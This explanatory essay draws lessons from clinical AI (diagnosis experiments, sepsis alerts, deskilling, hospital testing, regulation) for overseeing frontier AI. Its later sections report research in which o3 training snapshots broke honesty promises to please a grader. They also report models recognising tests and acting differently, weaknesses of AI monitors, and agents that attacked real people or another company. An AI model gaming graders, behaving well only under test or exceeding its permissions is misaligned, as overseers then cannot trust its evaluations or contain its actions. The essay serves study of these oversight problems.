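The fourth row of the table comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were each to be the cause. They also showed the clinicians AI predictions, some from a reasonably accurate model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave every patient aged 80 or over a high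 probability of pneumonia.

Half the clinicians also got a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the heatmap for the model biased by age highlighted low bone density, which has no bearing on pneumonia. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to reject the prediction.

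The accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The loss was 2.3 points smaller with heatmaps, but the interval (−2.7 to 7.2) is consistent with either no effect or a useful one. Based on the figures without heatmaps, showing clinicians the model would lower their accuracy overall if the bias affected more than about one case in five.

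A heatmap shows where the model's evidence came from, but the clinician still has to judge whether that evidence makes sense. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. This may be why software that marks polyps has done better in trials than software that proposes diagnoses. A doctor can check a marked polyp by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes almost as much work as making one.

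The FDA's exemption for decision-support software depends on clinicians being able to review the basis for a recommendation. The exemption does not cover software that analyses images, so the heatmap result does not apply to it directly. But the result suggests that regulators should test whether clinicians can use an explanation to spot errors before treating the explanation as a safeguard.

### Two opinions about the same X-ray

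Doctors can also err by giving AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess stored chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as judged by a panel of five chest specialists. Yet the radiologists performed better on average only when they saw the clinical history, not when they saw the AI's predictions.

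The average combines gains and losses. The predictions helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and did harm when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. More information would never make radiologists do worse, on average, if they combined it correctly, so these radiologists must have combined it badly.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own. A simplified version of the researchers' model is:

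ln(final odds) = ln(radiologist's own odds) + b × ln(strength of the AI's evidence)

Here b is 1 if the radiologist gives the AI full weight and less than 1 if they give it too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients like this one have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow that is six times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. That raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI's estimate is based only on the same shadow, so it is also 40%.

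The AI has added no new information, so the probability should stay at 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's opinion as separate evidence will multiply the odds by six again and get 80%. If b is one half, the result is 62%, which is still too high. The researchers show that if giving the AI too little weight were the only mistake, it would just waste some of the AI's value. Treating the two opinions as independent can make a radiologist perform worse than they would alone.

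*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examines who benefits from AI, using 140 radiologists' results from this line of experiments. Error was the gap between the radiologist's stated probability and the panel's, on a scale of 0 to 100. Unaided errors were about 6 to 14 points. AI cut some radiologists' average error by up to 1.4 points and raised others' by up to 1.3. Neither years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging nor familiarity with AI predicted who would benefit.

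Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more either. They seemed to at first because of regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a case without AI will probably do better on the same case next time, with or without help. The pattern disappeared when the researchers measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. The size of the AI's errors predicted the benefit better than the radiologist's skill did. A hospital therefore can't use seniority to decide who should get the software, and it would do more good by choosing a more accurate model.

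The chest X-ray model dates from 2019, and current models should make fewer mistakes. But a better model won't stop a radiologist from counting the same shadow as evidence twice, once from their own reading of the X-ray and once from the model's.

### When people and AI do better together

Breast screening provides the best evidence that radiologists and AI can correct each other's mistakes. In the German PRAIM study, the software's prompts led to cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, and radiologists found some cancers that the software had missed. The software never determined alone which women were recalled, so the study can't show that the combination was better overall than AI alone.

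How doctors use a language model seems to matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, then tried a more structured approach on the same cases. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model wrote a comparison that listed their agreements and disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

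Doctors scored 85% when they saw the model's analysis before answering, 82% when they answered first and then revised after seeing it, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The structure probably helped, since the model alone scored about the same in both trials. However, the 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later reached 82%, so some of their improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time. This doesn't affect the result for the group that saw the model's analysis first.

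Doctors using the model did not score higher than the model alone, which scored 87%, whether they or the model went first. The difference between the model and the assisted doctors was not statistically significant. When doctors went first and then consulted the model, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

Going first should protect a doctor's independence, but these doctors pasted their answers into the system, which made the model's analysis less independent. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the model went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should withhold the doctor's answer until the model has given its own.

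Another approach is to divide the cases between radiologists and AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, given how radiologists use AI, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. The AI would decide those where it was very confident, and a radiologist would take the rest without seeing its prediction. If radiologists could learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own evidence properly, many more cases would benefit from both. MASAI used a milder version, in which the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram. In the Spanish trial that let software clear low-risk mammograms alone, radiologists found more cancers but also recalled more women.

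Doctors don't always copy what AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients for specialist consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying, from the doctors' notes, which patients had used the chatbot. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but the trial did not test what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

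### Alert fatigue

Staff who get too many false warnings start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Even with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. If each check takes five minutes, that is roughly two to three hours of work per case.

A nurse who skips an alert to look after another patient is usually right to do so, because most alerts are false, but true alerts look the same as false ones. Hospitals can raise the alert threshold or mute repeated alerts, but they will then miss some cases or catch them later. They can also have a dedicated nurse review the alerts first, as Kaiser Permanente does, but that costs money.

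Staff also reject advice for reasons other than false alarms. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a 2024 statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithmic aversion, in which people reject advice because it comes from a machine. In Kenya, clinical officers seldom followed the language model's red warnings in full, although experts judged nearly all the warnings sound. A hospital can't tell from a count of rejected alerts whether the software is poor or the staff are tired, so somebody has to review a sample of them.

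The remedies for alert fatigue may also make automation bias worse, because staff who rarely see a false alert may stop checking for one. In the mammogram experiment, ten correct suggestions in a row were enough to make radiologists trust the system.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

If doctors rely on software, they may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced polyp-marking software. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). That drop of six percentage points is nearly as large as the eight-point gain that randomised trials have found from using the software.

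All 19 doctors were experienced, so the result can't be explained by beginners who had never learned to work without the software. But the study was observational, and patients may have changed between the two periods. Once the centres had the software, patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower (11% to 47%), according to HMP Global Learning Network, but unrecorded differences could still have affected the result. The study also involved only one AI system, according to The Decoder, and three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts.

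A later Norwegian trial looked for the same effect and did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

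| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal | Adjusted odds, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The lower end of the interval for experienced doctors is a fall from about 28% to 23%, so the Norwegian trial's results are compatible with a substantial loss. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, which make up many of the extra polyps found with the software. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes their result less certain.

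Beginners may even learn from the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with it did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. Loss of skill is a real possibility but has not been established. A clinic can guard against it with little effort by turning the software off for some colonoscopies and tracking each doctor's detection rate.

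### How many hospitals test their models

Even careful clinicians can't detect some faults, because they see one patient at a time. They can't tell that a model misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, or that Black patients have to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. Finding such faults requires comparing many patients' scores with their outcomes, and in most cases the hospital has to do this.

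A survey of more than 2,400 US hospitals in 2023 found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to test than those that used them to choose outpatients for follow-up. That is worrying because the cost algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients was used for that kind of outpatient selection.

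In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger system or built the models themselves. Independent hospitals that buy a model may therefore be the least able to tell whether it works for their patients.

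More recent figures from ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, show that most hospitals with predictive AI evaluated models for accuracy and bias in 2024 and checked them again after launch. Fewer did so for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested only its sepsis alert could still report that it evaluates its models. Three-quarters of hospitals also said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluation. Sharing brings in more expertise, but it can leave nobody clearly responsible for switching off a bad model.

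### Why a good alert looks worse

After launch, a hospital has to check whether drift has made the model less accurate. The easiest check compares this month's inputs and scores with those at launch. If a laboratory changes its units or a data feed breaks, the average score may jump overnight, and staff can fix the fault without waiting for data on patient outcomes. This check will miss a change in what the inputs mean, such as when doctors start ordering a lactate test for everyone instead of only the sickest patients.

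To catch that, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes, but the outcomes depend on how staff responded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alert flags 1,000 patients a year. In a silent trial, 200 of the flagged patients deteriorate, as do 100 patients who weren't flagged. The hospital then switches the alert on. The table shows what the hospital would see if staff prevented half the deteriorations among flagged patients, and what it would see if the alert prevented none and the model had drifted.

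| | Silent trial | Alert on, and it works | Alert on, but the model has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 200 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| PPV | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 50% | 33% |

PPV halves and sensitivity falls in both cases. The total number of deteriorations differs (200 against 300) only because the example holds everything else constant. If the hospital also admitted healthier patients that year, so that only 100 unflagged patients deteriorated, the last two columns would be identical.

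Retraining the model on these records could be dangerous. The 100 patients in the middle column had all the warning signs but came to no harm because staff treated them. The retrained model would therefore give a lower score to the next patient with the same signs.

One remedy is to hold back some alerts at random. If a hospital suppresses the alerts for 100 of 1,000 flagged patients, this held-back group gets the care it would have had without the software. When the alert works, about 20% of the held-back group deteriorate, compared with 10% of the other 900. When the model has drifted and the alert does nothing, the rate is 10% in both groups. The rate in the held-back group therefore shows how accurate the model still is, and the difference between the groups shows how much good the alert does. The held-back group's records are also the right ones to retrain the model on.

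This method is slow and can harm patients. With 20 deteriorations among 100 patients, the true PPV could be anywhere from 13% to 29%, so the hospital could detect only a large change from a year's data. If the alert works, about ten patients a year deteriorate because the hospital withheld it. Withholding alerts is easy to justify while nobody knows whether they help, as in a randomised trial, but becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit builds up. The hospital could reduce the harm by withholding alerts only for patients just above the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful, but it would then learn little about the sickest patients.

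A hospital can also evaluate a model without withholding alerts, by comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as researchers did at Stanford. But this also provides no information about patients with very high scores. The hospital could instead count rescue treatments, such as a transfer to intensive care, as events the model correctly predicted. But the alert itself prompts some of those treatments, so a useless alert would appear accurate if doctors acted on it.

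The problem is smaller when treatment can't change the answer. For example, a biopsy shows whether a woman has cancer regardless of why her doctor ordered it. Errors are still hard to catch among women who weren't recalled, because a missed cancer may not appear for a year or more.

### What the rules ask of hospitals

US rules on AI have required more of software makers than of hospitals. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required makers of certified record systems to tell customers how they had built and tested the predictive tools they supplied. It did not require hospitals to use the information, and in December 2025 the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirement. A separate anti-discrimination rule from 2024 did require hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use characteristics such as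 race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on AI in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals test tools before use, monitor them afterwards and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

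The European Union's AI Act is stricter, requiring hospitals that use high-risk systems to assign competent, trained people to oversee them, monitor how they work, keep their logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It also requires makers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The experiments above give little reason to think that awareness is enough, since the doctors in Pakistan had been taught to evaluate AI output and still followed bad advice. Both sets of requirements were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year.

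Individual doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and the fact that the system made it doesn't count as a reason. Doctors who get dozens of alerts a day don't have time to do this for each one, but doing it for the few most important decisions would also give the hospital a record of when its staff reject the software's recommendations.

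## What does this record teach about more capable AI systems?

The record of clinical AI is good evidence of how companies, buyers and overseers behave when a tool is easy to adopt and expensive to test. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A sepsis model gives the same score whether or not anyone is testing it, but a frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Local testing and randomised rollout, as used in medicine, can still catch a frontier model's errors when they are frequent, visible and recoverable, but protect much less against errors that are rare, hidden or permanent.

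### Three readings of the medical record

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread over decades, much like electricity, while organisations learn to use it. They also argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden impacts. If they are right, errors will surface while the stakes are limited, and institutions will have time to adapt. AI companies make a similar case for releasing models in steps and learning from each one before releasing a stronger one, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

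Medicine gives this view some support. Outside researchers found the faults in Epic's first sepsis model, and Epic replaced it with a better one. Early mammogram software didn't improve accuracy, but a later generation did well in a large randomised trial. The errors affected patients one at a time, so people had a chance to learn from them.

Other people see the same history as a warning. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before most of the independent tests of it, although Narayanan and Kapoor use it to illustrate why AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency* reports that Epic released no peer-reviewed evidence of the model's accuracy and paid some hospitals up to $1 million each to adopt it. With mammogram software, nine years passed between the first FDA approval and the first large study that found no benefit. Each of these tools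 did one job, and researchers could check its results against a diagnosis. The evidence still took years, and it could take longer for systems that do thousands of different jobs.

But much of the delay in producing evidence in medicine came from weak incentives. Regulators seldom required trials, and audits of cleared devices found that patient-centred outcomes were very rarely measured. Once funded, a large trial of breast screening produced a useful answer within a few years. Frontier developers might produce evidence sooner than medical companies did if governments or customers insisted on it.

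A third view is that clinical models are a poor comparison because they do not pursue aims, notice when they are being tested or act across many domains. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the benchmarks companies report. By contrast, a hospital that doubts its sepsis model can at least count how many flagged patients became septic.

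### Poor labels and gullible graders

A common mistake in specifying goals for medical AI was to choose a poor label. The health-cost algorithm, for example, predicted spending when hospitals wanted to find the patients most in need. Developers of language models face a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, and the model may learn to pursue the score itself.

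Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. They compare it to the pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals, since both can produce the right output for the wrong reason. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one experiment, they proceeded as follows:

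1. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set implied the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work.
3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A large gap meant that the model's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted.

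| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers could have stated in the prompt what the grader rewarded, but the model might then have responded as if the statement were false or the situation were a test. The later snapshot broke the promise about 87% of the time even before training on any of the documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing.

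Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots also more often followed the grader's preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use, though the strength of the trend varied. These results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader's preferences, but they don't show how the released version of o3 behaves, because the snapshots had no safety training.

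The health-cost algorithm was easier to fix, because the records already contained a better label, and tests at other hospitals can expose shortcuts in X-ray models. Neither remedy works as well against reward-seeking. Suppose that on some training task the developers want answer *a* and the grader rewards answer *g*:

- If *a* and *g* are the same, a model that does what the developers want and a model that does what the grader wants get the same score.
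- If *a* and *g* differ, the model that does what the grader wants scores higher.

Therefore, if the reward-seeker correctly predicts what the grader will reward, training can favour it or treat the two models equally, but never favours the model that does what the developers want. More varied tasks don't change this, because each new task also has a grader. A better grader makes the two models behave alike more often during training, but doesn't determine what the reward-seeker will do when nobody is grading it.

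The closest medical parallel to a reward-seeking AI may be Epic's first sepsis model. The University of Michigan reported that it did no better than a coin toss until doctors had acted. A model that relies on its overseers' judgement is least useful before they have made one. Højmark and colleagues similarly expect a reward-seeker to be least reliable where oversight is absent or flawed. But Epic's model had no beliefs about doctors, whereas o3's behaviour changed when researchers changed its beliefs about the grader.

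The record of clinical AI is a fair warning that developers will optimise whatever is easy to score, but the remedies used in medicine may not be enough for more capable systems. Gradual release would not have been enough either, because the finding about o3 came from researchers with access to internal snapshots, and the public could not have made it by using the finished product.

### When the system may notice the overseer

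Clinicians check an AI system's output against the patient, the scan and the laboratory results. Automation bias weakens that check, but the evidence doesn't depend on the software. Developers of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking many actions, often use a second language model as a monitor. The monitor reads the agent's actions and sometimes its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem, and can block harmful actions.

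*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in May 2026, drew on 25 interviews with experts. It concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked but depended on features of current models that were likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. By December the institute had evidence from its own pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

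A model's chain of thought resembles the heatmaps clinicians saw in the respiratory failure experiment. Both are meant to show why the system reached its answer, and both can mislead an overseer who relies on them. A clinician can look at the X-ray instead, and someone overseeing an agent can look at what it did, but the experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm.

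Frontier models are also increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, according to the May report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 real tasks. In 10,000 tests that it can't tell from real tasks, researchers should see about ten harmful acts. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, they should see about one, and they will underestimate the danger tenfold. Running 100,000 tests would make their estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Hospitals have many problems measuring a sepsis model's accuracy, but the model doesn't change its behaviour when it is being tested.

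The arithmetic of false alarms in medicine also applies to monitoring AI agents. Suppose one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 9,999, or about 105 false alarms for each true one. If people have to review every flag, they will probably start approving the flagged actions without looking, much as hospital staff dismiss sepsis alerts. A second automated check could reduce the load, but it might miss the same cases as the first.

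The comparison with clinical AI breaks down for the models, but it still holds for the people who oversee them. Some clinicians defer to software and some hospitals don't test their models, and some engineers who supervise agents do the same. AISI's May report warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. Much the same happened in hospitals that used predictive models without checking their accuracy.

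### Which medical practices carry over

Local testing is the easiest practice to transfer to more capable AI systems. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) notes that researchers who tested Epic's second sepsis model in four health systems recommended that hospitals run their own validation studies. A company that adopts an AI agent has even more reason to test locally, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the model alone could therefore miss both its abilities and its faults. Local testing works only if the test cases resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for open-ended work, and if the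 model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

Silent running works when hiding the output doesn't change what happens next. That holds for a sepsis score or a model that gives advice, but an agent's later steps depend on the results of its earlier ones. Suppose an agent shadows a human worker and would choose the same action 95% of the time. The chance that it would match the worker for 20 steps in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In most cases, the agent would have reached a situation that the silent test didn't cover. Running the agent in a simulation avoids this problem but may make it easier for the agent to recognise that it is being tested.

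Randomised rollout can show whether an AI system saves time, improves work or causes common errors, but it is a poor way to detect rare disasters. If a model completes *n* independent tasks without a serious failure, the upper 95% limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. After 10,000 such tasks, the true rate could still be about three in 10,000, or up to 300 failures a day for a system that does a million tasks a day. Randomised rollout also works only if harm stays within the group that uses the system. If an agent damages software that both this group and the comparison group depend on, comparing them will not reveal the damage. If a trial causes an irreversible catastrophe, its results come too late to prevent it.

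Incident reporting works only if somebody notices the error. Medical reporting captured broken scanners much better than cancers that software failed to mark. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) gives a more encouraging example from frontier AI. In August the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. It paused its riskiest tests of this kind, tightened limits on the agents' internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its work. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

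These responses are good evidence that institutions can learn from early failures, and they came faster than most corrections in medicine. But AISI's incident was visible and recoverable. If an agent quietly weakened a safety test, the failure might never be noticed or reported.

Approval before sale also assumes that a medical product can do no harm until somebody uses it on patients. AI companies use their models internally long before release. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An equivalent of FDA clearance for frontier AI would therefore have to begin during training.

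### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within an AI company and examine its systems before and after release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

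The details of an embedded evaluation matter more than the label "embedded". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe narrower arrangements than METR has at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
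|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, with their reasoning, and selected internal tests |
| What the company can keep out of print | Information in predefined sensitive categories | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
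| Can the evaluator say that redactions affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thinks the programme is worthwhile but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

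Giving an evaluator access doesn't by itself let outsiders check its conclusions, as METR's work at Anthropic illustrates. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review, relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its next assessment and no longer faced a veto. Yet *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps.

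Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if faster progress is dangerous. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell good evaluators from lenient ones.

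When University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's first sepsis model, they knew less about how Epic had built it than METR knows about Anthropic's models. But their hospital held both the model's scores and the patients' records, so they could compare the two and publish an embarrassing result that Epic disputed. At a frontier company, the developer holds both the model and the records, and controls outsiders' access to them.

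Evaluators can also depend on AI companies for money. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. It also acknowledges, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such work. Public funding would reduce this dependence, but evaluators would still need permission to see the evidence unless the law gave them a right to it.
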